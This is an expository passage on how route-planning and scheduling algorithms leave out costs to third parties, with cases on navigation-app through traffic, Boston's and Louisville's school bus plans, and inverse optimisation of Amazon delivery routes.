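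In the example, drivers spend 11% more time travelling when they choose their own routes than they would at the system optimum. If the travel time on every road rises linearly with the number of cars, the excess is at most a third on any network. Boyles and colleagues cite studies that put the difference at a few percent for the road networks of Istanbul and Chicago. They add that traffic on particular roads can differ by more, which is what matters to the people who live there. Even the system optimum counts only drivers' time, not the noise or danger to residents.

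### Through traffic in residential streets

*Integrating ethical, societal and environmental issues into algorithm design courses* (Bellenguez, Brauner and colleagues, 2025) describes what happens when navigation apps direct long-distance traffic onto local roads, sometimes to save a negligible amount of time. One extra car makes little difference, but many users get the same advice. This causes queues, noise and pollution in residential areas, danger outside schools, and traffic jams that block access to hospitals. The extra traffic also wears out roads that weren't built for it, and local authorities and residents pay for the repairs.

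Their evidence comes largely from newspapers. Johnson, Henderson and colleagues (2017), in *Beautiful…but at What Cost?*, also mention widespread complaints about Waze and calls by city councillors to limit where apps can send drivers, but describe the evidence as anecdotal. Such reports establish that the problem exists, but not how much of the traffic on a given street is there because of an app.

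Some local authorities have responded by reserving streets for residents, lowering the speed limit to 30 km/h, or introducing speed bumps, traffic lights and one-way systems. Others change a road's official category to mislead the algorithm. Lyon has its own transport app. A city can build its priorities into such an app, but Bellenguez and colleagues point out that people driving through, the drivers a city most needs to reach, don't adopt local apps.

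France also has a 2022 law requiring navigation platforms to offer more environmentally friendly routes and display pollution levels. According to Bellenguez and colleagues' summary, a route on secondary roads should also shorten the journey by at least 10%. The 20-minute route past two school gates would fail this test if it used secondary roads and the 22-minute alternative did not, since it saves only about 9%. On a two-hour drive, a short cut would have to save at least 12 minutes. The rule protects residents from drivers who would save little time, without anyone having to put a price on noise or danger.

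### What happens as more drivers use the apps

Researchers can vary the number of app users in a simulation, which is hard to do in a real city. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2024) simulates traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome, using GPS data and the routes that leading providers recommend. As more drivers followed the recommendations, traffic and emissions became concentrated on fewer roads. Routes were up to 14% less diverse when all drivers followed the recommendations than when none did.

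Carbon dioxide emissions fell when only a small share of drivers used navigation services. The reduction shrank as the share rose, and past a threshold it disappeared or became an increase. The threshold depends on the city and the service, so Cornacchia and colleagues give no single safe level of adoption. A trial with a few thousand users could show lower emissions but reveal little about what would happen if everyone used the app.

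Rerouting can also benefit residents. *Who Breathes the Detour?* (2026) simulates traffic in Schattdorf, a Swiss village with several parallel routes. Without rerouting, the houses with the most nitrogen dioxide were clustered on streets in the south-west of the village. When the simulation selected 5% of vehicles for rerouting every six minutes, this cluster largely disappeared. Raising the share to 10% or 15% made almost no further difference, because most drivers who had a faster alternative were already using it. Carbon monoxide hardly changed. The result comes from a single run for one July evening, and a village with only one main road would have little to gain.

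These findings are probably compatible. Rerouting can relieve an overloaded street if nearby streets have room, but it can also concentrate traffic by giving the same advice to drivers who would otherwise have chosen different roads. Which effect is larger depends on the local road network and the number of people using the app.

### An audit of beautiful, safe and simple routes

Johnson and colleagues carried out their audit partly because of the complaints about Waze. They wanted to know what happens to people other than the traveller when an app optimises for something other than time. Previous studies of such routes had usually measured only the extra minutes or miles for the traveller.

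They generated about 5,000 random trips in each of four cities: San Francisco, New York, London and Manila. For the two American cities, they also used the start and end points of real taxi journeys. For every trip they calculated the fastest route from speed limits, without traffic, and compared it with up to three alternatives:

- For the scenic route, they listed up to 1,000 of the fastest routes and picked the one with the highest average beauty score. The scores came from the words people had attached to photos and tweets from each small patch of the city.
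- The safe route was the fastest one that avoided the tenth of census districts with the most homicides, car robberies and drug offences for their area. Fast roads through those districts stayed open. They had the crime data for this only in New York and San Francisco.
- For the simple route, they used the same kind of list as for the scenic one, but picked the route with the least complicated junctions and turns.

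They then measured each route's turns, its beauty, and its time on motorways and on slow neighbourhood streets. They also counted how many routes used each stretch of road under each objective, and checked the household incomes of the areas that gained or lost traffic.

Scenic routes scored two to three times as high as the others on the study's own measure of beauty. On trips of 10 to 11 km, they had four or five more turns than the fastest route, and turns across traffic are associated with collisions. On scenic routes, 25% to 50% more of the travel time was on slow streets, most of which run through residential areas. In San Francisco, the share of time on motorways fell by about 70%. Optimising for scenery put more than 100 additional routes, out of about 5,000, on some roads around Golden Gate Park and Central Park.

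Safe routing had more local effects. It moved traffic from the Tenderloin, a poorer part of San Francisco, to motorways and to streets just outside the blocked districts. Simple routes had two or three fewer turns than the fastest ones and used motorways more, without favouring or avoiding any particular area.

The table gives the average of median household incomes in the areas that gained and lost traffic.

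| Trips | Scenic: gained traffic | Scenic: lost traffic | Safe: gained traffic | Safe: lost traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, taxi | $97,639 | $92,135 | $76,660 | $59,279 |
| San Francisco, random | $93,579 | $99,039 | $87,352 | $72,566 |
| New York, taxi | $91,737 | $88,209 | $91,870 | $98,779 |
| New York, random | $56,885 | $55,902 | $59,110 | $60,338 |

Safe routing moved traffic towards richer areas in San Francisco, but in New York it moved taxi trips towards poorer ones. Scenic routing in San Francisco moved taxi trips towards richer areas but random trips towards poorer ones. The differences for random trips in New York are within the margin of error. An auditor who tested only one city, or only random trips, could reach the wrong conclusion about whether richer or poorer areas get the extra traffic.

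Residents of a quiet street may be glad to lose traffic while a shopkeeper there loses customers, so it is also not obvious who has reason to complain. Before the 2016 Olympics, Waze introduced an option in Rio de Janeiro to avoid high-crime areas, and critics objected that it would unfairly keep traffic and potential customers away from poorer districts. Johnson and colleagues suggest avoiding such areas only when traffic is light, favouring them at busy times, and defining a safe route as one with a low risk of collision.

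Johnson and colleagues also requested routes from Google Maps and MapQuest. Both companies' routes resembled the simple routes more than the fastest ones, and neither company seemed to be avoiding particular neighbourhoods. The researchers found no major externalities compared with the fastest route, but this comparison can't show whether fastest-route navigation itself harms residents. They looked only at the first set of directions, so they would have missed short cuts that an app suggests during the drive. They could not test Waze because it offered no public way to request routes automatically.

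Even so, their method doesn't need access to a company's objective function. Anyone who can request enough routes can compare them with a known baseline and map which streets gain traffic. The extra travel time for the alternative routes shrank as trips got longer, but the extra turns and the change in road types persisted, which measuring travel time alone would not have shown.

### Cleaner air for the traveller

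Travellers might also prefer a route with cleaner air. Avci, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Travel Time—Pollution Exposure Trade-off in Urban Route Choice*, estimated fine-particle pollution from traffic on the streets of New York City, using a model from the US Environmental Protection Agency of how exhaust spreads. They found that parallel streets next to each other can differ by a factor of two or more. They define a traveller's exposure on a road as its pollution level multiplied by the time spent there, and score each road as

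minutes × (1 − α + α × pollution level)

The best route is the fastest one when α is 0 and the one with the least exposure when α is 1. Suppose one route takes 20 minutes at a pollution level of 0.2 and another takes 25 minutes at 0.1. Their exposures are 4 and 2.5, so the slower route is healthier for the traveller. The algorithm selects it once α exceeds about 0.77. Avci and colleagues solve for different values of α to produce a range of compromises, and leave the traveller to decide how much extra time to accept for less exposure.

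They applied this to about 790,000 pairs of start and end points, representing 1.48 million daily commuters. Compared with the fastest route, the lowest-exposure route reduced exposure by a median of about 42% (mean 38%) and took a median of about 28% longer (mean 34%). That adds about three minutes to a typical trip of ten and a half minutes. The study does not estimate the health benefit. Avci and colleagues expect the effect on deaths in New York to be small, because the city's air is fairly clean by world standards and people spend little of the day commuting.

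The fastest routes mostly used highways, while the low-exposure routes tended to use local streets, which have cleaner air partly because fewer cars use them. Avci and colleagues assumed that rerouting does not change traffic speeds or pollution levels, but acknowledge that this would not hold if many people used such routes. Their exposure measure covers people in vehicles but not those who live beside the road.

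Suppose, using invented numbers, that a driver leaves a motorway with no houses beside it and takes a residential street, which reduces the driver's exposure by 2 units. If the car's exhaust adds 0.01 units for each of 300 residents, their combined exposure rises by 3. The objective, which counts only the driver's exposure, improves by 2, although total exposure rises by 1. If the motorway were lined with flats and the side street with warehouses, the same detour could benefit everyone.

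Adding an attribute for the traveller therefore doesn't always move a burden to someone else. Simple routes mostly send drivers to motorways, which are meant for heavy traffic. The risk is greater with scenery, quiet and clean air, because drivers tend to find these where there are few cars, and each extra car leaves a little less for the residents. To check, researchers could put the rerouted cars back into the pollution model and add up the exposure at people's homes. The Schattdorf simulation did this for one village, but the New York study did not.

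### Should the roads carry the cost instead?

One could reply that an app should just find good routes for its users, leaving whoever runs the roads to deal with the side effects through road design, tolls and closures. This works in Braess's example, where closing the new road brings everyone back to 83 minutes. A toll that drivers dislike more than 13 extra minutes of travel has the same effect, because the new route then seems worse than the old ones even when the new road is empty.

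The reply has other merits. A toll or closure applies to every driver, including those who don't use an app. Local authorities also answer to voters, and Bellenguez and colleagues argue that setting priorities for public space is the authorities' job. In Rio, by contrast, a private company decided which 25 areas its users should avoid.

But physical changes to roads also have drawbacks. Residents pay for the speed bumps and have to drive over them every day, and the traffic may just move to the next neighbourhood. Tolls based on delay don't account for noise and danger unless the authority charges for those too.

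Authorities can also make mistakes if they forget that drivers will respond to changes in the roads. In another example from Boyles and colleagues, 30 drivers choose between a long road that always takes 50 minutes and a short one that takes 45 minutes plus one minute for each car using it. Five take the short road, and every journey lasts 50 minutes. The authority then improves the short road, cutting its time to 40 minutes plus half a minute per car. Drivers switch to it until 20 are using it, and every journey still lasts 50 minutes. People who live on the short road now have four times the traffic.

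Traffic lights can cause similar trouble. In the textbook's example, an engineer retimes a signal by a standard rule, drivers change their routes, and the engineer retimes it again. Journeys that took 2.1 minutes at the start take 5.1 after ten rounds and 16.6 after twenty.

Public authorities should decide how much traffic a street carries, but that does not fully justify leaving the app alone, because many of their measures work by changing how the app scores routes. A 30 km/h limit diverts through traffic partly because it adds minutes to the app's estimate for the street, and a residents-only rule has little effect on drivers whose app doesn't include it. Bellenguez and colleagues propose that companies and local authorities agree on a way to feed local decisions directly into route planning. The algorithm would then treat those decisions as constraints, and residents might need fewer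 speed bumps. The large platforms have partnerships with local authorities, such as Waze's Connected Citizens Program, but according to Bellenguez and colleagues these cover only large cities. They also warn that such partnerships can make an authority dependent on a private company, with no guarantee that the arrangement will last.

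## School buses in Boston and Louisville

Unlike a navigation company, a school district is accountable to the families whose mornings it schedules. In 2017 Boston Public Schools used an optimisation algorithm to plan its bus routes, and then to choose when each school should start. The district adopted the routes, which saved money, but withdrew the new start times about two weeks after its governing committee voted for the change.

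### One bus, several schools

A Boston school bus carries children for only one school at a time, but it can serve several schools in a morning if they start at different times. Changing one school's start time can therefore disrupt the routes of others. *Optimized school bus routing helps school districts design better policies*, an account by INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, reports that one such change in 2016 unexpectedly added more than $1 million to costs. Ten people worked overtime for two months to draw up the schedules, and transport took over a tenth of the district's $1 billion budget.

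In April 2017 the district published its routing constraints and approximate student addresses, and invited outsiders to propose better routes. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won. Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019), in *From School Buses to Start Times*, describe their method, which has four steps:

1. Assign each student to a stop within walking distance, using as few stops as possible.
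2. Link each school's stops into bus trips, and do this several times to get different versions. Some versions need fewer buses, while others give children shorter rides.
3. Choose one version for each school so that as many buses as possible can go on to serve another.
4. Give every bus its schedule for the whole day.

The third step matters most. In simulated districts, choosing between two sets of routes for each school cut the number of buses by 20% compared with having only one set. The best routes for one school may finish too late for its buses to serve the next.

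The algorithm found routes for Boston that needed 530 buses, compared with 650 under the manual plan. The district cautiously took only 50 buses off the road in the first year, saving about $5 million. The average ride stayed at around 23 minutes. Minimising the number of buses did little harm here because constraints protected much of what families cared about, including walking distance, riding time and wheelchair access.

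### How the model scored start times

Choosing start times is a much larger problem. If each of 125 schools can start at any ten-minute mark from 7:30 to 9:30, there are about 10¹³⁹ combinations, and finding the true cost of even one means planning all the routes again. Bertsimas and colleagues used a proxy. For any two trips that one bus could make in succession, they took the gap between the end of the first and the beginning of the second and calculated

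score = −(*T* − gap) ÷ *T*

where *T* is the longest gap that still counts as a good fit. Longer gaps score zero. If *T* is 40 minutes, a gap of 10 minutes scores −0.75 and a gap of 30 scores −0.25. The algorithm adds up these scores for every pair of schools and looks for the lowest total, so it favours start times that keep buses busy.

The first version of this proxy left too few schools with early or late starts, which increased the number of buses it was supposed to reduce. The team added a term that rewards spreading out the start times. In one simulated district, the start times selected with the corrected proxy required 136 buses, while dividing the routes equally among three start times required 151.

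Anything else the district wants can enter the score if somebody can express it as a cost for a school starting at a given time, or for two schools starting at a given pair of times. Bertsimas and colleagues list many possibilities:

- how far a school moves from its present start time
- what parents and staff said they preferred
- late starts for high schools and early finishes for elementary schools
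- the needs of particular schools, such as those with many special-education students
- clubs and activities that require a school to finish by a certain hour
- partner schools that need similar times, or rival schools that should not let out together
- equity between groups of schools

The equity term is the squared difference between two groups' average costs. If one group of schools has an average cost of 3 and the other 5, the term is 4. The term is 0 if both groups average 3, but also if both average 5. On its own, the term doesn't show whether a plan has helped the worse-off group or made the other group worse off.

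The final score is a weighted sum of the chosen objectives, and the district sets the weights. The team explored tens of thousands of trade-offs and showed officials a selection of the resulting plans side by side. For each plan, officials could see how many high-school students would start early, how many younger children would finish late, how well the times matched the survey, and how many buses were required. A separate curve plotted survey satisfaction against the number of buses. Each extra point of satisfaction could require dozens more buses and cost tens of millions of dollars. Bertsimas and colleagues say the district had never before been able to see any of these trade-offs in numbers.

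### What Boston asked for

The existing start times were unfair. A 1990 policy put schools into three groups, starting at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30. The groups were meant to swap start times every five years, but nobody enforced this. By 2017, elementary schools in richer neighbourhoods tended to start later, with a correlation of 0.78 between household income and start time. Poorer high-school students were more likely than others to start before 7:30. Early starts are especially hard on teenagers, whose body clocks keep them from falling asleep early.

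Before it proposed anything, Boston Public Schools collected survey answers from 6,365 parents and 2,102 staff and held 17 public events, according to its slides for the school committee, *Adjusting School Start Times* (2017). The survey asked people to rate each start time between 7:00 and 9:30 on a scale of 1 to 7. Times between 8:00 and 8:30 were the most popular, but at one elementary school every possible time had at least one parent who liked it and one who disliked it. One parent suggested largely setting preferences aside and concentrating on children's biological needs and efficiency.

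The district more or less followed this advice. It dropped the average survey score as an aim and adopted broader goals from the consultation. It wanted more high-school students to start after 8:00, fewer elementary students to finish after 4:00, priority for schools with high special-education needs, and savings to spend in classrooms. It also wanted to achieve these goals fairly. The table combines results from Bertsimas and colleagues with figures that the superintendent, Tommy Chang, gave to parents, according to GBH's *Parents Demand District Ditch Early Classes for Elementary Students* (2017).

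| Share of students | Existing times | Proposed times |
|---|---|---|
| High school, starting before 8:00 | 74% | 6% |
| Elementary, finishing after 4:00 | 33% | 15% |
| White elementary students, starting before 8:00 | 10% | Just under half |
| Black elementary students, starting before 8:00 | 31% | Just under half |
| Latino elementary students, starting before 8:00 | 27% | Just under half |

The plan did very well on its stated aims. Chang presented the last three rows as an improvement in fairness, but the gap between the groups disappeared because early starts became more common for all three. Black and Latino elementary school children were also more likely to start before 8:00 than under the old plan.

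On 6 December 2017 the school committee voted unanimously for reform. Bertsimas and colleagues say it adopted criteria that all future timetables should optimise, while *5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered* (2017) says it approved a plan for the next school year. The new times affected 105 of the 125 schools (84%). The Jamaica Plain Gazette described the reaction as "a smattering of applause and a chorus of boos".

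### The protests

Parents objected mainly to the new times for younger children. WBUR's *BPS Reschedules Start Times, Parents Push Back* (2017) cites Mendell Elementary School, where the day would end at 1:55 instead of 4:10. Patrick Banfield, an attorney whose wife also worked, said his five-year-old might have to spend 11 hours a day at school. He expected after-school care to cost parents thousands of dollars more. Boston Magazine's *City Councilors Criticize Changes to Boston Public School Start Times* reports that Tito Jackson, a city councillor, supported later high-school starts but called a 7:15 start for younger children tone-deaf to working families.

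On 22 December the district shelved the plan. Chang wrote to families that the changes had "caused a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended" (GBH, *Boston Public Schools Reverses Decision to Change Start Times*, 2017).

### Was disruption in the model?

The model could include disruption as an objective. Limiting change from current start times is the first item in the team's list of objectives explored with the district, but it was not among the broad goals that came out of the consultation. The chosen plan changed start times at more than four in five schools, some by over two hours. Bertsimas and colleagues do not report the final weights, but if disruption had any weight, it was too small to prevent these changes.

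The goal of fewer late finishes shows how this could happen. Suppose a school of 300 children now finishes at 4:10 and could finish at either 3:55 or 1:55. Both times meet the goal, so the algorithm will choose 1:55 if that makes the bus schedule even slightly cheaper. If the score also charged $1 a year for each minute that each child's day moves, finishing at 3:55 would add $4,500 and finishing at 1:55 would add $40,500. The 1:55 finish would then have to save at least $36,000 more on buses than the 3:55 finish, which is about a third of the roughly $100,000 Boston saved for each bus it removed.

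The charge of $1 is arbitrary, and the real cost to families could be much higher. If a hundred of those families each had to pay another $3,000 a year for care, the total would be $300,000, or about the cost of three buses. The district's budget would not show this cost. It was an externality as well as an omitted attribute, because parents paid it while the district kept the savings.

A constraint would also have helped. Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, points out in *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI* (2018) that the team could have ruled out extremes such as a 1:30 finish. This would probably have reduced the savings, which the district estimated at up to $18 million, but Bertsimas and colleagues do not say by how much.

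The district's own slides list a need for more before- and after-school care at schools with early or late hours. People raised this concern during consultation, but it never became part of the objective function, perhaps because it looked like a matter for a different department.

### Bad objective or unfair status quo?

Ito at first blamed the city's political process for giving the algorithm the wrong priorities, in a Boston Globe article he co-signed with Kade Crockford of the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts. Some weeks later, members of the MIT team showed them a photograph of the protesters, nearly all of whom were white, in a district where white families make up about 15% of the school population. Ito came to believe that the plan was better for most people, and that families who had benefited from the old start times had defeated it. He thought the district heard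 mostly from families who lost out because those who gained probably paid less attention to the plan.

This argument has considerable merit. The old start times favoured richer neighbourhoods, and any plan that shared out the early starts would have given some to families who had avoided them. A penalty on disruption would have made this inequality harder to correct, because it protects existing advantages too. If the penalty had been large enough, poor teenagers would still have been starting at 7:30.

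But the photograph shows who came to protest, which is weak evidence about who would have been harmed. A parent with an hourly job and no money for child care may have had more to lose than an attorney from a school day ending at 1:55, and less time to attend a meeting. Parents and students working with the Boston Education Justice Alliance also opposed the plan. In the Boston Teachers Union's *BPS Start Time Process Showed Little Respect for Parents, Students*, they said the changes would be an inconvenience for some parents and a severe hardship for others, and accused the district of using equity and savings as excuses.

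The survey cannot settle the matter either. Response rates were lower at schools with more disadvantaged students, and Bertsimas and colleagues say it is unclear whether families with different incomes want different start times for their younger children. In any case, both readings can be true, because the old timetable was unfair and the new one burdened families in a way that nobody had counted. An objective that penalised early finishes for young children, but gave no weight to keeping each school's old time for its own sake, might have dealt with both problems.

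### Why people think of some objectives only when they see the plan

Experiments on how people list their own objectives suggest why the strongest objection came after the vote, even though the district had spent 18 months consulting people. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked business students to write down everything that mattered to them in an important personal decision. The students then saw a master list of about thirty objectives, ticked those that were relevant to them, and marked which of these they had already written down in some form. They had recognised the rest of the ticked objectives only with the help of the list.

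In the first study, 84 students imagined choosing a business school again, a decision they had recently made. The second study repeated this with 102 executive students, who waited a week before ranking their objectives so that they would be less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves. In the third, 33 students who were choosing a summer internship had a week to think about their objectives, with a reminder halfway through. The table covers only the people who completed the tasks correctly.

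| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants counted | 62 | 70 | 28 |
| Relevant objectives, on average | 13.6 | 14.3 | 14.8 |
| Of these, already on their own list | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Recognised only on the master list | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.9 |
| Failed to list their most important objective | 10% | 35% | – |
| Failed to list at least one of their top five | 71% | 79% | – |

People missed slightly more than half of their own objectives, and a week of thinking did not seem to help. In the third study, participants rated the objectives they had recognised but not listed as almost as important as those they had listed (6.8 versus 7.4 out of 9).

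Bond and colleagues partly checked whether people will tick almost anything on a list by having them rate an objective that no participant had mentioned, about mentoring other employees. It got an average rating of 2.9, so participants were willing to call an objective unimportant. But all the participants were business students, the third group was small, and Bond and colleagues did not test whether a fuller list leads to better decisions.

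They found a similar pattern at a company. One of them, Ralph Keeney, interviewed 12 executives at the disc-drive maker Seagate about the objectives of its new software business, prompting them with questions about customers, employees and shareholders. Each could then correct a written summary. Together the executives produced 39 objectives and agreed that the combined list was right. On average, each had mentioned only 36% of it.

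Bond and colleagues think people picture a decision too narrowly and come up with only the objectives that this picture suggests. This fits Boston well. A parent rating a 7:30 start on a survey will think about waking a child and catching a bus. When the same parent reads that school will end at 1:55 next September, they have to work out who will pick the child up. Most parents could hardly have objected to the trade-off between age groups because, as *Computers can solve your problem. You may not like the answer* (The Boston Globe, 2018) reports, few had understood that later high-school starts would mean sending younger children to school earlier.

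The experiments suggest that an objective function based faithfully on what people say they want could still leave out about half of what they would agree was relevant. Combining many people's lists helps, as it did at Seagate, because people see on others' lists what they had forgotten to put on their own.

### Consulting people about actual plans

Members of the Boston team tried again in San Francisco, where the school district asked for help in December 2020 after California passed a law requiring later starts for older students. According to UVA Darden, the business school where Arthur Delarue now teaches, the researchers used a simpler estimate of bus costs, which let them produce a timetable in tens of seconds instead of the 30 minutes it took in Boston. They built the method into a spreadsheet, so officials could tick a condition, see how it affected the timetable, and change their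 minds.

The speed mattered because it let people react to one plan and ask for another. The Boston team had computed many more timetables than anyone could discuss, but most families first saw how the policy would affect their own school when the district announced its choice. The San Francisco team also switched from looking for the best timetable to looking for a few thousand that would keep bus costs under control, and let people who knew the schools choose among them.

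The district changed the times of all 133 schools in 2021. *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, a study of the project, puts the savings at more than $5 million a year and calls this the first such change in the United States to come from optimisation. A survey in 2022 went to about 27,000 parents and staff. *Surprise?* (2023), a Georgia Tech student analysis of the results, reports that families gave the new times an average of 3.26 out of 5. The average was 3.41 among Asian families, 3.24 among white families and 2.98 among African American families, just below the neutral score of 3.

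San Francisco also had advantages that Boston lacked, so the calmer reception there cannot all be credited to the spreadsheet. The law gave the district little choice but to change its school times, and schools were teaching online when it chose the new ones, so the change disrupted fewer family routines.

In a later simulation, *Let's Have a Conversation*, Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026) had language models play parents, principals and officials who wanted a timetable for ten San Francisco schools, while another program proposed timetables. The two main concerns in their version of the problem are transport costs and changes to existing start times. The simulated stakeholders got the timetable they valued most in 17% of cases when they had to say everything at once, and in 65% when they could respond to proposals. Each stakeholder started with preset preferences, so the result is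 better evidence that people need several rounds to explain what they want than that they discover new wants along the way.

Before any vote, a district could reasonably publish a few draft timetables showing every school's start and finish times, and ask families what problems each one would cause them. A list of concerns that others have raised would remind them of problems they might forget. Officials should then compare who replied with who attends the schools. Ito suggests deliberative polling, in which a representative sample of residents discusses the options for several days. This would reduce the advantage of groups that can bring many people to a weekday evening meeting. None of these methods can settle how much teenagers' sleep should count against younger children's afternoons, which remains a political decision.

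Boston kept part of the reform. The district had been using the routing algorithm for two years when the INFORMS account was written, after the district and MIT had competed for a 2019 prize. Start times had not changed, but the committee's policy still required future timetables to optimise explicit, measurable objectives.

### Louisville: an accepted aim and the wrong facts

Hardly anyone in Louisville would have disputed the aim of getting every child to school and home with the drivers available. In 2023 the city's district, Jefferson County Public Schools, had about 600 drivers, too few for its old routes. The routing company AlphaRoute planned fewer routes, with more work for each driver and school start times spread more widely across the morning. On the first day of school, in August, the last children got home at nearly 10 p.m. The district cancelled classes while it tried to fix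 the plan.

An outside audit in 2024 traced much of the trouble to missing or incorrect data in the plan about how long buses spend at each stop, how many children would ride, whether they could walk safely to their stops, and transfers between buses. AlphaRoute disputed the audit's account of its part. Who should have supplied or checked the data matters for assigning blame, but errors in the data make buses late regardless of who was responsible.

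Suppose a planner allows 30 seconds at each of 20 stops, but on the first day small children need 90 seconds to find their seats or the adult who is meeting them. The bus finishes its first trip 20 minutes late. If it then serves two more schools on similar routes, with no slack in the timetable, it finishes the second trip 40 minutes late and the third an hour late. With 15 minutes of slack in each trip, it would finish the third only 15 minutes late. Boston's planners built in slack by making buses arrive 10 or 15 minutes before school, although unloading might take only three. However, slack uses drivers' time, and Louisville was short of drivers.

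If more children ride than the planner expected, the bus takes longer to load and may run out of seats. If the map of permitted stops wrongly includes one across a dangerous road, the algorithm will use that stop whenever it shortens a route, and parents will refuse it. Transfers spread delays from one route to another, because a bus that waits for a late one also becomes late.

Changing the objective function would not have fixed any of this. An algorithm that minimised children's time on the bus would have miscalculated that time just as badly, and a survey of parents' priorities would not have revealed how long it takes 20 six-year-olds to board. Planners can find such mistakes by timing drivers on a sample of routes, preferably with children on board, and by rerunning the plan with slower stops and more riders to see when the last child gets home. If one extra minute per stop adds hours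 to the day, the plan is too fragile to use, however few drivers it needs.

The district was still short of drivers the following spring. For the 2024–25 school year it stopped running buses to most of its magnet and traditional schools, which draw students from across the county. This made the remaining routes easier to staff, but thousands of families had to arrange their own transport to school.

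## Parcel routes and what drivers know

Louisville's planners had the wrong figures for how long a bus spends at each stop, an error any driver on the route would soon have noticed. Parcel drivers learn similar things about their rounds, and many change the order of stops that the routing software gives them. At one large soft-drinks company, three out of four deliveries in a year did not follow the planned sequence, according to Supply Chain Management Review's *Learning from route plan deviations in last mile delivery*. If drivers have good reasons for these changes, the changes are evidence of what the software leaves out.

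Zattoni Scroccaro, van Beek and colleagues (2023) suggest several reasons in *Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems*. Drivers know where to park and where to find petrol stations and other facilities, and they avoid narrow or slow streets. *Generating Practical Last-Mile Delivery Routes Using a Data-Informed Insertion Heuristic* adds changing traffic and whether anyone is home to take the parcel.

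### The Amazon challenge

In March 2021 Amazon invited researchers to build models that would order delivery stops as its experienced drivers do. *2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (Merchán, Arora and colleagues, 2022) describes the 9,184 routes in the data, which Amazon drivers completed in 2018 around Seattle, Los Angeles, Austin, Chicago and Boston. Contestants trained their models on 6,112 of the routes, and Amazon evaluated the models on the other 3,072. An average training route had 148 stops and took 8.1 hours, 3.6 of them travelling and 4.5 at the stops.

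For each route, the data include the order in which the driver visited the stops, the estimated travel time between every pair of stops, the size of each package, any delivery window and whether the delivery succeeded. Amazon also rated each route as low, medium or high quality, based on delivery defects and measures of driver experience, customer satisfaction and productivity. The evaluation set contains only high-quality routes.

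The data do not include the order of stops that Amazon's software had planned. Researchers can compute their own routes and compare the drivers' routes with those, but not with the instructions the drivers received.

Amazon scored each model by how closely its sequence of stops resembled the driver's:

score = sequence deviation × edit penalty ÷ number of edits

Sequence deviation measures how much the model's order of stops differs from the driver's. The edit penalty is the total penalty for turning one sequence into the other, and takes account of the travel times between stops. Dividing it by the number of edits gives the average penalty per edit. A perfect copy of the driver's sequence scores 0, and finding a quicker route than the driver's earns no credit.

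### Working back from a choice to a weight

Inverse optimisation starts from decisions people have made and works back to the objective functions under which those decisions would be best. It usually assumes that the constraints are known. Unlike the inverse reinforcement learning that Google used for Maps, it treats a whole plan as one decision. This suits a delivery round, where the driver has to visit every address but can choose the order.

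Suppose that a driver can complete a round in three ways. Some stops are hard because there is nowhere to park, and parking gets worse during the morning, so the number of hard stops depends on the order. The driver picks a 30-minute route with 2 hard stops over a 27-minute route with 5 and a 33-minute route with 1. Let the cost of a route be

cost = minutes + *w* × hard stops

The chosen route is at least as good as the 27-minute one if 30 + 2*w* ≤ 27 + 5*w*, so *w* must be at least 1. It is at least as good as the 33-minute one if 30 + 2*w* ≤ 33 + *w*, so *w* must be at most 3. The driver's choice is therefore best if a hard stop counts as 1 to 3 minutes.

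| *w* | Cost of 30 min, 2 hard stops (chosen) | Cost of 27 min, 5 hard stops | Cost of 33 min, 1 hard stop | Shortfall of the chosen route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 27 | 33 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 31 | 29.5 | 33.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 32 | 32 | 34 | 0 |
| 2 | 34 | 37 | 35 | 0 |
| 3 | 36 | 42 | 36 | 0 |
| 4 | 38 | 47 | 37 | 1 |

The shortfall is the amount by which the chosen route costs more than the best available one. With several attributes, let *x* be the list of a plan's attributes, *x̂* the list for the plan somebody chose, and θ the list of weights. Multiplying each attribute by its weight and adding up gives the plan's cost, θ·*x*. The inverse problem is then to find weights for which

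θ·*x̂* ≤ θ·*x* for every plan *x* that the constraints allow

and to do this for every recorded decision at once. Real decisions are rarely consistent enough for that, so researchers often look for the weights that make the average shortfall as small as possible.

### Why repetition does not narrow the range

If the driver faces the same three routes on a hundred mornings and makes the same choice each time, the records contain a hundred copies of the same two inequalities, so the range is still 1 to 3. A program that returns *w* = 1.7 has picked one value from that range, and 2.6 would fit the records equally well.

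*Pooled Inverse Optimization* (Ahmadi, Ganjkhanloo and Ghobadi, 2026) proves a general version of this for problems in which the costs and constraints are linear. The allowed plans then form a shape with flat sides. Unless the weights make all the plans along an edge equally good, the best plan is a single corner, and it stays the best when the weights change a little. The weights that fit a given corner form a cone. In the driver's case, if *a* is the weight on a minute and *b* the weight on a hard stop, the choice fits any pair for which *b* lies between *a* and 3*a*. On a graph of *a* against *b*, these pairs fill a wedge that starts at zero. The wedge depends only on which corner the driver chose, so seeing the same choice again does not narrow it.

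Repetition does help if the records are inaccurate. A patient who keeps a food diary for months may be following one underlying diet, with errors and small variations from day to day. The pooled method fits a single decision to all the entries, then finds the cone of all objectives that would explain it. With one version of the method, the expected error in the estimated decision is at most 2σ/√*K*, where *K* is the number of observations and σ measures the size of the noise. Quadrupling the number of entries halves this limit but doesn't narrow the cone of objectives that would explain the true decision.

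Pooling also saves a lot of computing time. In a test with 50 variables and 10,000 observations, pooling took a median of 8 milliseconds with that version and 8 seconds with a version that uses absolute errors. The standard method, which estimates a separate best decision for each observation, did not finish within the time limit even with 100 observations.

Narrowing the range for *w* requires seeing the driver choose between different routes. Suppose the next choice is between 40 minutes with 3 hard stops and 44 minutes with 1. These tie when *w* is 2, so taking the 40-minute route narrows the range to between 1 and 2, and taking the 44-minute route narrows it to between 2 and 3. If the driver chose consistently, five choices that each halve the remaining range would reduce its width from two minutes to about four seconds.

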